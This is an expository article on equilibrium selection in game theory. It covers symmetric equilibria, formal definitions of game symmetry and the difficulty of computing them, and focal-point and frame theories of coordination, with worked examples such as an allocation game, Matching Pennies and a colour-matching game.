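# Symmetric equilibria and the problem of choosing among equilibria in games

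## Games with several equilibria

Game theory is the study of situations in which the result for each decision-maker depends on everyone's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and in those games the concept alone does not determine what the players will do or should do. Game theorists call the problem of picking one equilibrium "equilibrium selection".

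One old approach to this problem uses symmetry. In some games, the players or some of their actions are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves every payoff unchanged. In a symmetric equilibrium, interchangeable players all use the same strategy. This is appealing because such players have no obvious way to settle into different roles. However, a symmetric equilibrium can give low payoffs, even in a game with two players and two actions.

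### Strategies, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

The simplest description of a game is its normal form. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines a game in normal form as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and independently, and each receives their payoff for the resulting combination.

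The payoffs are utilities, not sums of money, and they reflect a player's attitude to risk. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, trace this to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the field in 1944. They showed that if a player ranks lotteries over outcomes consistently enough, each outcome can be given a number so that the player always prefers the lottery with the higher average. So a player whose payoffs for three outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and tossing a fair coin between the other two.

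This matters because players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. Write sᵢ(aᵢ) for the probability with which player i takes action aᵢ. Since the players choose independently, the probability of a whole combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, and player i's expected payoff is the average over all combinations:

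uᵢ(s) = Σₐ s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ) × uᵢ(a)

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), a two-page note, introduced the definition, describing an equilibrium as a list of strategies that "counters" itself.

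A year later, in *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) added the condition most often used in practice to find equilibria. A list of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so if one of those actions had a lower payoff than another, the player could gain by moving probability from the worse action to the better one. A player who mixes in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent among all the actions in the mix. Nash also proved in this paper that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

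### The allocation game

Two people have to fill two roles. Both roles need filling, one is better than the other, and each person must claim a role without knowing what the other will claim. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, use games of this kind, with any number of players, as a stylised model of committee assignments in a legislature, household chores and sales territories, among other things. If the claims all differ, everyone gets the role they claimed. If any two coincide, everybody gets nothing. With two players, a good role worth 2 and a lesser role worth 1, the payoffs are as follows (Player 1's comes first):

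| | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses High | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses Low | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Textbooks know a close relative of this game as the Battle of the Sexes.

Two equilibria are easy to see. If Player 1 chooses High, Player 2 does best with Low, which gives 1 instead of 0. If Player 2 chooses Low, Player 1 does best with High, which gives 2 instead of 0. So High for Player 1 and Low for Player 2 is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In each, the player who chooses High gets 2 and the other gets 1.

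The third equilibrium is mixed, and Nash's condition finds it. Suppose that Player 2 chooses High with probability q. Player 1 then compares two numbers:

- High pays 2 when Player 2 chooses Low, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − q).
- Low pays 1 when Player 2 chooses High, so its expected payoff is q.

Player 1 will mix only if both actions have the same expected payoff. If q is the probability that Player 2 chooses High, this requires 2(1 − q) = q, so q = 2/3. By symmetry, Player 2 will mix only if Player 1 chooses High with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore chooses High with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3.

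The game has no other equilibria. If one player uses a pure strategy, the other's only best response is the opposite action, so the result is one of the pure equilibria. If one player mixes, that player must be indifferent between the two actions, which requires the opponent's probability to be 2/3, so the opponent is mixing too. The total of three is consistent with van Damme's explanation that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, and that a typical game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones.

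The payoff is low because the players often collide. Both choose High with probability 4/9 and both choose Low with probability 1/9, so more than half the time they get nothing. If each tossed a fair coin instead, they would choose different roles half the time and do slightly better, with an expected payoff of 3/4 each. But this is not an equilibrium, because against a fair coin High gives an expected payoff of 1 and Low gives 1/2, so each player would switch to always choosing High. In equilibrium, players choose High just often enough that its greater risk of collision offsets the better role's higher payoff.

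It is less clear what it means to play a mixed strategy. Taken literally, it means that each player consults a randomising device, which van Damme finds hard to accept for an important decision. Players also have no incentive to choose the equilibrium mixture. If the opponent chooses High with probability 2/3, a player's expected payoff is 2/3 from High, Low or any mixture of the two. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution in which each player's payoffs include a tiny private element that the opponent cannot see. Each player then has a definite favourite action and takes it, but the opponent, who does not know the private element, can only assign probabilities to the possible actions. As the private element shrinks, these probabilities approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

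On this second reading, the figure of 2/3 describes what Player 2 believes about Player 1, and the players don't randomize. Hillas and Kohlberg think game theorists are coming to prefer this reading. They accept its drawback, which is that players can learn from such a pair of beliefs what the game is worth to them, but not which action to take. A player can use the mixed equilibrium as advice on how to act in the allocation game only on the literal reading.

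### The colour game

In the allocation game, the players have to take different roles, and they disagree about who should get the better one. There is no such disagreement in a second example, where two players each name a colour. If they name the same colour, they both receive the payoff attached to it. Otherwise, they both get 0.

| Both players name | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Red | 10 |
| Yellow | 12 |
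| Blue | 12 |
| Green | 12 |
| Two different colours | 0 |

In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask readers which of four colours they would name to match a partner whose identity they don't know. Each of the four matches is a pure equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to another colour gets 0. The players have identical interests, but each still has to guess which colour the other will name.

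### Why several equilibria are a problem

The standard argument for Nash equilibrium is indirect. Suppose a satisfactory theory of rational play recommends a strategy to each player, and all the players know the theory. If a player could gain by ignoring the recommendation, that player would not follow it, and the theory would fail. So the recommended strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. Van Damme reports that Nash reasoned this way, and that one of Nash's premises was that "a rational prediction should be unique".

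The argument shows that a unique recommendation has to be an equilibrium, but it does not show which one to recommend. The allocation game has three equilibria, so players who know only that they should play their part in some equilibrium may choose different ones. If each plays their part in the equilibrium that gives them the better role, both choose High and get 0.

Nash had seen this difficulty. His 1951 paper calls a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that players who draw their strategies from different equilibria still end up in an equilibrium. In every two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibria are interchangeable and all worth the same to a given player, so having several causes no problem. In other games it often does, and the paper includes small examples that Nash labels unsolvable.

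One of these resembles the allocation game. It has two pure equilibria: one gives the first player 1 and the second player 2, and the other gives them 2 and 1. Unlike in the allocation game, the payoffs from a mismatch are negative and unequal. Nash remarks that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards the first equilibrium, but he does not say why. A plausible reason is that the actions in that equilibrium risk a loss of at most 1, while those in the other risk a loss of 4. If so, the players were using information about the payoffs that is not part of the definition of equilibrium.

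Having several equilibria also causes trouble for prediction. The textbook chapter *Refinements of Nash's equilibrium in static and dynamic games* calls Nash equilibrium "close to vacuous" in such games. This is too strong as a general claim, because even in these games an equilibrium never uses an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. But it is about right for a single play of the allocation game. The mixed equilibrium gives all four outcomes positive probability, so predicting that the players will play some Nash equilibrium rules out none of them.

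### Refinement and selection

Game theorists have responded to multiple equilibria in two ways, which Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish by the problem each is meant to solve. Equilibrium refinement is based on the idea that some equilibria are defective, and looks for conditions that any reasonable way of playing must meet. Equilibrium selection deals with there being too many equilibria, and tries to narrow them down, if possible to one.

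Refinements typically aim to rule out equilibria that rest on empty threats. In an example from Hillas and Kohlberg, Player 1 can end the game at once, which gives 2 to Player 1 and 5 to Player 2, or pass the move to Player 2. Player 2 then chooses between an outcome that gives 4 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2 and an outcome that gives both players 0. In one equilibrium, Player 1 ends the game because they expect Player 2 to choose the outcome with zeros. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, since Player 1 would get 0 instead of 2 and Player 2's choice is never carried out. But if Player 2 did have the move, they would choose 1 over 0, so Player 1 has no reason to expect the zeros. The economist Reinhard Selten made this point in 1965, and a large family of refinements grew out of it.

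None of these tests helps to choose among the equilibria of the allocation game. Its two pure equilibria are strict, meaning that each player would lose by deviating, and van Damme observes that a strict equilibrium passes every test of this kind that anyone has proposed. The mixed equilibrium is not strict, but it contains no empty threats, since the players move once and at the same time. The blog note *Refinements and Selection* (2010) attributes to the game theorist Roger Myerson the general point that even a refinement that captured rational behaviour exactly could leave several equilibria, as in the Battle of the Sexes.

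A refinement can keep an equilibrium even when every player would prefer another. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game in which the players get 10 each if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and 0 otherwise. They concede that the equilibrium worth 1 is unintuitive but maintain that it is self-enforcing. A rule that discards it because its payoffs are lower is a selection rule. The most ambitious attempt at selection is Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, which proposes rational criteria for choosing a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game.

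The requirement that an equilibrium respect the symmetries of its game is neither clearly a refinement nor clearly a selection rule. It does not behave like a refinement because, in the allocation game, it rules out both pure equilibria, which are as self-enforcing as equilibria can be. It leaves exactly one equilibrium in that game, as a selection rule should, but it leaves several in other games.

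Requiring symmetry leaves only the mixed equilibrium in the allocation game. It treats the two players alike and gives each an expected payoff of 2/3. Either pure equilibrium gives one player 2 and the other 1, so even the player with the lesser role gets half as much again as under the mixed one. Both players would therefore prefer either pure equilibrium, including the one that favours the opponent. One partial reason to choose the mixed equilibrium anyway, given by Kuzmics and colleagues, is that the players may have no cue or label to settle who takes which role. Whether that reason is good enough, and when it applies, is disputed.

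An analyst choosing a solution to a game with several equilibria can first find the game's symmetries and then decide which of them the players cannot break. The next steps are to find the equilibria that respect those symmetries, decide whether to require symmetry at all, and choose among the equilibria that remain. The answer may change if the players share a signal, belong to an evolving population, meet repeatedly, or are trained artificial agents.

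## How to find the symmetries of a game

The allocation game has an obvious symmetry: exchanging the players leaves the game unchanged, because they face the same choice with the same payoffs. High and Low are not interchangeable, because one role is worth more. In other games the symmetries are harder to see, and which symmetries a game has depends on the definition of symmetry.

### Nash's definition

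Nash gave a general definition in the 1951 paper. Treat every action of every player as a separate object, so that High for Player 1 and High for Player 2 are two different actions. A symmetry is a one-to-one map from this set of actions to itself that meets two conditions:

- It keeps each player's actions together. If one of Player 1's actions goes to Player 2, all of them do. The map on actions therefore also fixes a map on players.
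- It preserves payoffs. Whatever a player gets from a combination of actions, the player who takes their place gets from the relabelled combination.

Write φ for the map on actions and φ(a) for the combination that results from applying φ to every action in the combination a. If φ sends player i's actions to player j, the second condition is

uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(φ(a)) for every player i and every combination a.

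In the allocation game, let φ swap Player 1's High with Player 2's High, and Player 1's Low with Player 2's Low. When Player 1 chooses High and Player 2 chooses Low, Player 1 gets 2. In the relabelled combination, Player 2 chooses High and Player 1 chooses Low, and Player 2 gets 2. The other three combinations work the same way, so φ is a symmetry.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already defined a narrower notion, total symmetry, in 1944. A game is totally symmetric if all players have the same actions and any exchange of players, without renaming the actions, leaves the payoffs unchanged. For two players, this means that Player 2's payoff table is Player 1's with the rows and columns exchanged. The allocation game and the colour game are both totally symmetric. But total symmetry concerns only exchanges of players, so it does not capture the fact that yellow, blue and green are interchangeable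 in the colour game. Nash's definition also covers exchanges of actions and maps that exchange both players and actions.

### Matching Pennies

Some games have only symmetries that involve relabelling actions. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 if the sides match, and loses 1 if they differ. To keep the actions apart, call Player 1's up and down, and Player 2's left and right:

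| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses up | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This game is not totally symmetric. If we exchange the players and treat up and left as the same side of the coin, the combination (up, left) stays the same. Symmetry would require Player 2 to get the 1 that Player 1 got, but Player 2 gets −1. If we instead treat up and right as the same side, the exchange turns (up, left) into (down, right), which is also a match, so Player 2 again gets −1.

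Still, neither position looks better than the other. Tewolde and colleagues explain why with a symmetry that maps up to left, left to down, down to right, and right to up. One can verify this symmetry by checking each combination.

| Original combination | Player 1 gets | Relabelled combination | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, left | 1 | down, left | 1 |
| up, right | −1 | up, left | −1 |
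| down, left | −1 | down, right | −1 |
| down, right | 1 | up, right | 1 |

The second and fourth columns agree in every row. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the map also carries Player 2's payoffs over to Player 1. The map is a symmetry because it swaps the player who wants a match with the one who wants a mismatch, and also turns matches into mismatches.

### The symmetry group and its orbits

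Applying the Matching Pennies cycle twice gives another symmetry, which exchanges up with down and left with right and leaves the players in place. Applying it three times gives the reverse cycle, and applying it four times returns every action to where it started. In any game, performing one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and so does undoing one. The map that leaves everything in place is also always a symmetry. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group.

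In a small game, an analyst can find the whole symmetry group by checking every candidate map. A game with N players, where player i has mᵢ actions, has at most N! × m₁! × … × m_N! maps that keep each player's actions together. With two players and two actions each, there are eight. In the allocation game, the two that preserve payoffs are the exchange of players and the map that changes nothing. Four of the eight preserve payoffs in Matching Pennies.

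The colour game has 1,152 candidate symmetries, but there is no need to check each one. Players score only when their colours match, so a symmetry must rearrange the colours in the same way for both players. Red must stay red, because it is the only colour worth 10. The other three colours can go in any of six orders, with or without exchanging the players, which makes twelve symmetries.

The orbit of an action is the set of actions that the symmetries can turn it into. Every action belongs to exactly one orbit.

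| Game | Number of symmetries | Orbits |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation game | 2 | Both players' High; both players' Low |
| Colour game | 12 | Both players' red; both players' yellow, blue and green |
| Matching Pennies | 4 | All four actions together |

The later steps use only the orbits. Tewolde and colleagues show that a list of strategies respects a set of symmetries exactly when all the actions in each orbit have the same probability. In Matching Pennies, this means that each player must choose each side half the time. In the allocation game, it means that the players must choose High with the same probability, but it does not determine that probability.

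Orbits also depend on which symmetries the analyst includes. With only the action symmetries, the colour game has four orbits instead of two: red for Player 1, red for Player 2, and each player's set of other colours. With only the exchange of players, it also has four, one for each colour.

### Three or more players

For two players with fixed action names, exchanging the players either is a symmetry or isn't, but games with more players allow intermediate cases. Plan (2017), in *Symmetric n-player games*, calls a game weakly symmetric if, for any two players, some symmetry puts one in the other's place, even if the remaining players have to move as well. Intuitively, the game looks the same to every player.

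Plan separates this from total symmetry with a circular prisoner's dilemma. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and their payoffs are

u₁ = −a₁ + 2a₂, u₂ = −a₂ + 2a₃, u₃ = −a₃ + 2a₁.

A player who chooses 1 loses one unit of payoff and gives two units to one particular neighbour. Player 2 can help Player 1, Player 3 can help Player 2, and Player 1 can help Player 3. Moving everyone one place round the circle keeps this pattern, so the game is weakly symmetric. Exchanging only Players 1 and 2 breaks it. If Player 3 alone chooses 1, Player 2 gets 2 and Player 1 gets 0, although Players 1 and 2 made the same choice.

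Economists use games that are weakly but not totally symmetric. One is a well-known model of price competition in which four or more firms are located around a circle and each competes with its two neighbours. The players in such a game don't have to be arranged in a circle. Plan's other example is a knockout tournament with four contestants, in which any contestant can take any other's place as long as the first-round pairs stay together.

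These games lack anonymity, the property that a player's payoff doesn't change when two other players exchange actions. In the circular game, Player 1's payoff depends on whether Player 2 or Player 3 chooses 1. Plan proves that total symmetry is equivalent to weak symmetry plus anonymity. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, has the same result but calls weak symmetry "standard" and total symmetry "full". Ham regards both as kinds of fairness because players don't mind which position they are given, though under standard symmetry they may still mind how their opponents are arranged.

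Weak symmetry is usually enough for choosing an equilibrium. Plan shows that respecting every player symmetry forces all players to use the same strategy exactly when the game is weakly symmetric. By Nash's existence theorem, every finite weakly symmetric game therefore has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. But weakly symmetric games can lack a useful property of totally symmetric ones, which is that fixing the strategies of all but two players leaves a symmetric game between those two. In the circular game, once Player 3's action is fixed, Player 2 still affects Player 1, but not the reverse. So conditions that rule out asymmetric equilibria in totally symmetric games may not do so in weakly symmetric ones.

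Plan keeps action names fixed. Cao and Yang (2018), in *Symmetric games revisited*, study what happens without that restriction. Their broadest class consists of name-irrelevant symmetric games, in which every rearrangement of the players is part of some symmetry, if necessary with relabelled actions. Matching Pennies belongs to this class. The circular prisoner's dilemma does not, because no relabelling of actions can make Player 2's payoff depend on what Player 1 does. Neither notion therefore contains the other:

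| Game | Totally symmetric | Weakly symmetric | Name-irrelevant symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circular prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes | No |
| Matching Pennies | No | No | Yes |

Definitions for three or more players are also easy to get wrong. A much-cited 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin attaches the rearranged actions to the wrong players. Ham illustrates the error with a totally symmetric three-player game in which, if only one player chooses b, that player gets 3 and the others get 2. In one rearrangement, Player 1 takes Player 2's place, Player 2 takes Player 3's and Player 3 takes Player 1's. If only Player 1 chose b before, only Player 2 should choose it now, and Player 2 should get 3. The faulty formula assigns b to Player 3 instead, so it requires Player 1's payoff of 3 to equal Player 2's payoff of 2 and wrongly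 rejects the game as not symmetric.

*Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2019) proves that, with three or more players, the faulty condition holds only if all players get equal payoffs in every outcome, which would exclude any conflict of interest. Maskin told Ham that the error did not affect the 1986 results, but later authors have copied the definition.

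### Whether rescaled payoffs count

Suppose Player 2's payoffs in the allocation game are ten times as large, so that the good role is worth 20 to Player 2 and the lesser one 10, while Player 1's payoffs are still 2 and 1. Under Nash's definition, exchanging the players is no longer a symmetry, because their payoffs differ. The only symmetry left is the one that changes nothing, so all three equilibria are symmetric. But Plan notes that Harsanyi and Selten's definition also allows the map to rescale payoffs. Under their definition, exchanging the players is still a symmetry, and only the mixed equilibrium is symmetric.

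Harsanyi and Selten's version is better if the payoffs are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, because multiplying all of a player's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change how that player ranks lotteries. Best responses and equilibria therefore stay the same, and it would be odd if the choice among equilibria depended on the units. If the payoffs are instead sums of money that both players can see, or if an analyst means to compare the players' welfare, the larger stakes might be a reason to give Player 2 the good role, but utilities alone do not provide the information needed for that comparison.

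Allowing rescaling makes the search no harder, because we can first rescale each player's payoffs so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and then look for symmetries in Nash's sense.

An exchange of players must preserve more than their rankings of the outcomes to be a symmetry. Suppose the good role is worth 5 to Player 2 instead of 2, with every other payoff as in the original game. Both players still rank the good role above the lesser one and the lesser one above a collision. But in the mixed equilibrium, Player 1 must now choose High with probability 5/6 to keep Player 2 indifferent, while Player 2 still chooses it with probability 2/3. If the players exchange these probabilities, the result isn't an equilibrium, so the exchange isn't a symmetry.

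### How hard the search is

Checking one candidate map is routine. Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Linear Representation of Symmetric Games*, reduce it to linear algebra by writing the payoffs as a vector and testing whether it stays the same under matrices that represent the rearrangement. The difficulty is the number of candidates, which is already about 26 trillion for two players with ten actions each.

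Tewolde and colleagues compare the difficulty of finding a game's symmetries with the difficulty of two problems about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. An automorphism is a rearrangement of the points that preserves the pattern of lines, such as a quarter turn of a square. The graph automorphism problem is to decide whether a graph has any automorphism other than leaving every point in place. The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two graphs have the same pattern of lines when we ignore the names of the points.

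An algorithm is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Xiao, Besançon and colleagues (2025) note in *Graph Isomorphism* that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism or proved that the problem is NP-complete, which would place it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The best general algorithm, by László Babai, comes close to polynomial time. Quanta Magazine (2017) describes it as taking the problem "almost all the way" from hard to efficiently solvable.

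Deciding whether a game has any symmetry beyond the trivial one is as hard as graph automorphism, in the sense that an efficient method for either problem would give one for the other. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues translates in both directions:

- To turn a graph into a game, let two players each name a point. Their payoffs depend only on whether they name the same point, two points with a line between them, or two points without one. An extra action for Player 2 rules out exchanges of players. The symmetries of the game then correspond to the automorphisms of the graph.
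- To turn a game into a graph, draw a point for every player, every action and every combination of actions. Lines link players to their actions, and actions to the combinations that contain them. Further lines link each player to each combination and carry that player's payoff as a label.

The first translation uses only two players, so the problem is already this hard for two-player games, including zero-sum games and games in which the players have identical payoffs.

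The search becomes easier under either of two restrictions. One is a limit on the number of actions per player. The general algorithm takes time exponential in the total number of actions. But if each of N players has two or three actions, that total is at most 3N, while the payoff table has at least 2ᴺ entries for each player, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the table. The problem is hard when several players each have many actions.

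The other restriction is to look only for player symmetries, with action names fixed. Finding these takes polynomial time, however many actions there are. Total symmetry is even easier to test, since it is enough to check each swap of two players. If actions can be renamed when players change places, deciding whether any symmetry moves a player is as hard as graph isomorphism, even in two-player zero-sum games. Deciding whether a game is name-irrelevant symmetric is equally hard, as Cao and Yang had conjectured.

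Both efficient methods need the full payoff table. A graphical game is written in a compact format in which each player's payoff depends only on certain neighbours. Finding the symmetries of a game in this format is again at least as hard as graph automorphism, even with two actions per player.

### A symmetry hidden by labels

The quick test for total symmetry takes the names of the actions as given, a weakness that matters even in small games. In the textbook Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but Player 1 prefers the opera and Player 2 prefers a boxing match.

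| | Player 2 goes to the opera | Player 2 goes to the boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to the opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes to the boxing | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If we exchange the players but keep the names of the venues, the test fails because the payoffs don't match. When both go to the opera, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 1. An analyst who stopped here would conclude that the players are not interchangeable and would have no symmetry objection to the equilibrium in which both go to the opera.

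Call each player's favourite venue High and the other one Low. If both go to the opera, Player 1 has chosen High and Player 2 has chosen Low, and they get 2 and 1. If each goes to their own favourite, both have chosen High and they get nothing. The relabelled game is the allocation game, since each cell has the same payoffs in both. The missing symmetry exchanges the players and the venues together, and it rules out both pure equilibria.

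Cao and Yang call games like this renaming symmetric, because a suitable choice of names makes them totally symmetric. They point out that Matching Pennies is not renaming symmetric. If it were, some symmetry that exchanges the players would bring every action back to itself when applied twice. But in Matching Pennies, every symmetry that exchanges the players turns up into down when applied twice.

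Checking all eight candidate maps against Nash's definition reveals the symmetry in the Battle of the Sexes, whatever the actions are called. But the definition uses only the payoffs, and two people who both know the word "opera" may be able to use it to agree on a venue.

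## How to decide which symmetries the players cannot break

Two people in the Battle of the Sexes can meet without talking first if they share a word like "opera" for one of the venues and each expects the other to go to that venue. They can do this even though the payoffs are symmetric, because they can use the word to tell the venues apart.

A symmetry of the payoffs limits the players only if they share no other way to tell apart the actions or people it swaps. Game theorists call the labels and descriptions under which players see a game its frame. An analyst has to check whether the frame breaks a symmetry before requiring an equilibrium to respect it.

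### Schelling's focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling made frames a serious subject in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He gave nine coordination problems to "an unscientific sample of respondents", who did far better than chance. *Focal Points* (Janssen 1997), a survey of the work that followed, describes two of the problems. People who had to write down any positive integer wrote a large variety of numbers, but when they could win a prize only by matching someone else, two-fifths of them wrote 1. In the other problem, people had to match on heads or tails, and most chose heads. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that the players expect each other to choose because it stands out.

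In the first problem, players can settle on a number mainly by logic. Many numbers are somebody's favourite, but only one is the smallest, so a person looking for a rule that picks out exactly one number will soon arrive at 1. No such argument favours heads over tails, so the players have to know that heads is more prominent. Schelling thought that in most cases players needed both imagination to find a clue and logic to reason from it.

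Schelling also concluded that if ordinary people can use labels to coordinate, following a theory of rational play that leaves the labels out will make them do worse than they would have done without it.

This was awkward to turn into formal theory. The philosopher David Gauthier tried first, in 1975, with two people who want to meet at one of two London stations, Marylebone or St Pancras. Meeting at either is worth 5 to each. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there run to St Pancras, so St Pancras stands out. Gauthier replaced the choice between stations with a choice between seeking the station that stands out and picking one at random. Each gets 5 if both seek it and 2.5 on average otherwise, so both should seek it.

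Janssen reports Margaret Gilbert's 1989 reply that a player who can think of seeking the station that stands out can also think of seeking the one that doesn't. If both players seek the one that doesn't, they meet at Marylebone and also get 5. With only two options, a feature that makes one special also makes the other special, as the only one without it. Players can use the label to tell the stations apart, but it doesn't settle which one to go to.

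### Attainable profiles

Players must still tell actions apart first, and *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies what happens when they can't. Its players have identical preferences but are unsure how a partner will respond to a game with several equilibria, which limits the combinations of strategies they can bring about. A strategy profile is attainable if the players can follow it using only the distinctions they share. Crawford and Haller studied repeated games, where past play supplies new distinctions, but the restriction also applies to a single play.

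*Learning Frames* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2021) gives an example of how much a shared distinction can help players coordinate. Two players each choose one of five objects and win a prize if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the objects, they can do no better than choose at random and match one time in five. If one object is blue and the other four are green, and both players attend to colour, they can both choose the blue one and match every time. They still have no way to agree on a particular green object. A player who sees no reason to treat two objects differently must choose them with equal probability. Some authors call this the principle of insufficient reason, and others call it symmetry disqualification.

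Sometimes the payoffs alone distinguish one choice from the others. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) studies games in which the players win or lose together and have no labels to go by. One of its principles is to avoid, if possible, any choice that the players could confuse with an equivalent one and so lose. The colour game is similar if the players have no names for the colours. Yellow, blue and green then look alike, so players who guess among them get 12 a third of the time, or 4 on average. Red is the only colour that the payoffs single out, and matching on it gives them 10. If the players share names for the colours, they can match on yellow and get 12.

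The players themselves must be able to see the distinction. In the tables for the allocation game, "Player 1" and "Player 2" are the analyst's names. Two strangers who don't know which of them is Player 1 can't use the numbers to assign the roles. If a screen shows each of them their number, they can attain "Player 1 takes High", although each still has to guess that the other will read the numbers that way rather than as "Player 2 takes High".

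### Frames as a lattice

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2013) give a general account in *Hidden symmetries and focal points*. They represent a frame by a symmetry structure, which records what the players cannot tell apart. The structure has to be consistent with the payoffs, so a frame can separate yellow from blue, which have the same payoff, but it can't merge red with yellow, whose payoffs differ.

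Suppose two interchangeable players each choose A, B or C, and each get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Any rearrangement of the three actions leaves the payoffs unchanged. A frame then depends only on which actions the players can tell apart, and there are five possibilities.

| What both players can tell apart | Attainable strategies, the same for both players | Best attainable equilibrium |
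|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each action with probability 1/3 | The even mixture, worth 1/3 |
| A from the other two | B and C equally likely | Both choose A, worth 1 |
| B from the other two | A and C equally likely | Both choose B, worth 1 |
| C from the other two | A and B equally likely | Both choose C, worth 1 |
| All three | Any | Three equilibria, each worth 1 |

The first frame is the coarsest and the last is the finest. None of the three in the middle is coarser or finer than another. The frames form a lattice, which means that for any two frames there is a finest frame that is at least as coarse as both, and a coarsest frame that is at least as fine as both. Suppose one player has noticed only that A is different and the other only that B is. They have no distinction in common, so the first row applies and they match a third of the time. If they could pool what they have noticed, the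 last row would apply.

If A is now printed in red ink, both players can tell it from B and C. Three equilibria are consistent with this frame. Both players can choose A, which is worth 1. They can also both mix evenly between B and C, which is worth 1/2, or evenly among all three, which is worth 1/3. Both choosing B is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer attainable.

To choose among the attainable equilibria, the players need what Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm, a general rule that nobody designed for this particular game. One candidate is "play the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is exactly one". If A is in red, this rule selects A. If there are no labels, it selects the even mixture, which therefore counts as a focal point under their definition although nothing about it stands out. With three distinct labels, the rule fails because three equilibria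 tie, and the players need a further convention, such as alphabetical order. Finer distinctions never reduce what the players can achieve, but they can make it harder to agree on an equilibrium.

### When players notice different things

The table assumes that both players see the same frame. In Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory, from 1993, one player can notice something the other misses. Janssen explains it with ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, and the other nine blocks have a straight one. Two people each choose a block and win a prize if they choose the same one. Both notice the colours. Each notices the grain with probability v, which Bacharach calls its availability, and a player who has noticed it assigns probability v to the other having noticed it too.

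A player who misses the grain does best to pick one of the two yellow blocks at random. A player who notices it can also pick the wavy block. Those who notice the grain each match with probability v if they all pick the wavy block, and with probability 1/2 if they all pick yellow. So the theory predicts that they will pick the wavy block, which is rarer, when v is above 1/2 and a yellow one when v is below 1/2.

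A clue of this kind can make the players as a group worse off. Suppose v is 0.6. Both players notice the grain in 36% of pairs, and they match. Neither notices it in 16% of pairs, and half of those match. The remaining pairs never match, because one player picks the wavy block and the other a yellow one. The total is 44%, compared with 50% if everybody picked yellow. Players who notice the grain match 60% of the time instead of 50%, but those who miss it match only 20% of the time. The grain raises the overall rate only if v is above 2/3. A theory with a single shared frame predicts either that everyone picks the wavy block or that everyone picks yellow, so it cannot predict a rate below 50%.

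Janssen's 1995 theory differs from Bacharach's in how it handles ties. Bacharach lets the players settle on one of the best equilibria even if several are equally good. Janssen objects that people who decide separately cannot guarantee this, and applies the principle only when a single equilibrium is best. Suppose there are five blocks, of which one is blue, one yellow, one white and two green. Bacharach's principle allows both players to pick blue, or both yellow, or both white, while Janssen's doesn't select any of the three. If the players also treat options with tied payoffs as interchangeable, they have to mix evenly over the three single blocks, and they match a third of the time. If both instead pick a green block at random, they match half the time, so the least distinctive colour becomes the best choice, which Bacharach's principle would not predict.

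Other versions change how the labels enter the game. In Robert Sugden's 1995 theory, each player has a private labelling of the actions, and coordination depends on how closely the two labellings correlate. *Focal points in framed strategic forms* (Casajus, 2000) draws on Bacharach and on Crawford and Haller, and includes the frame in the description of the game.

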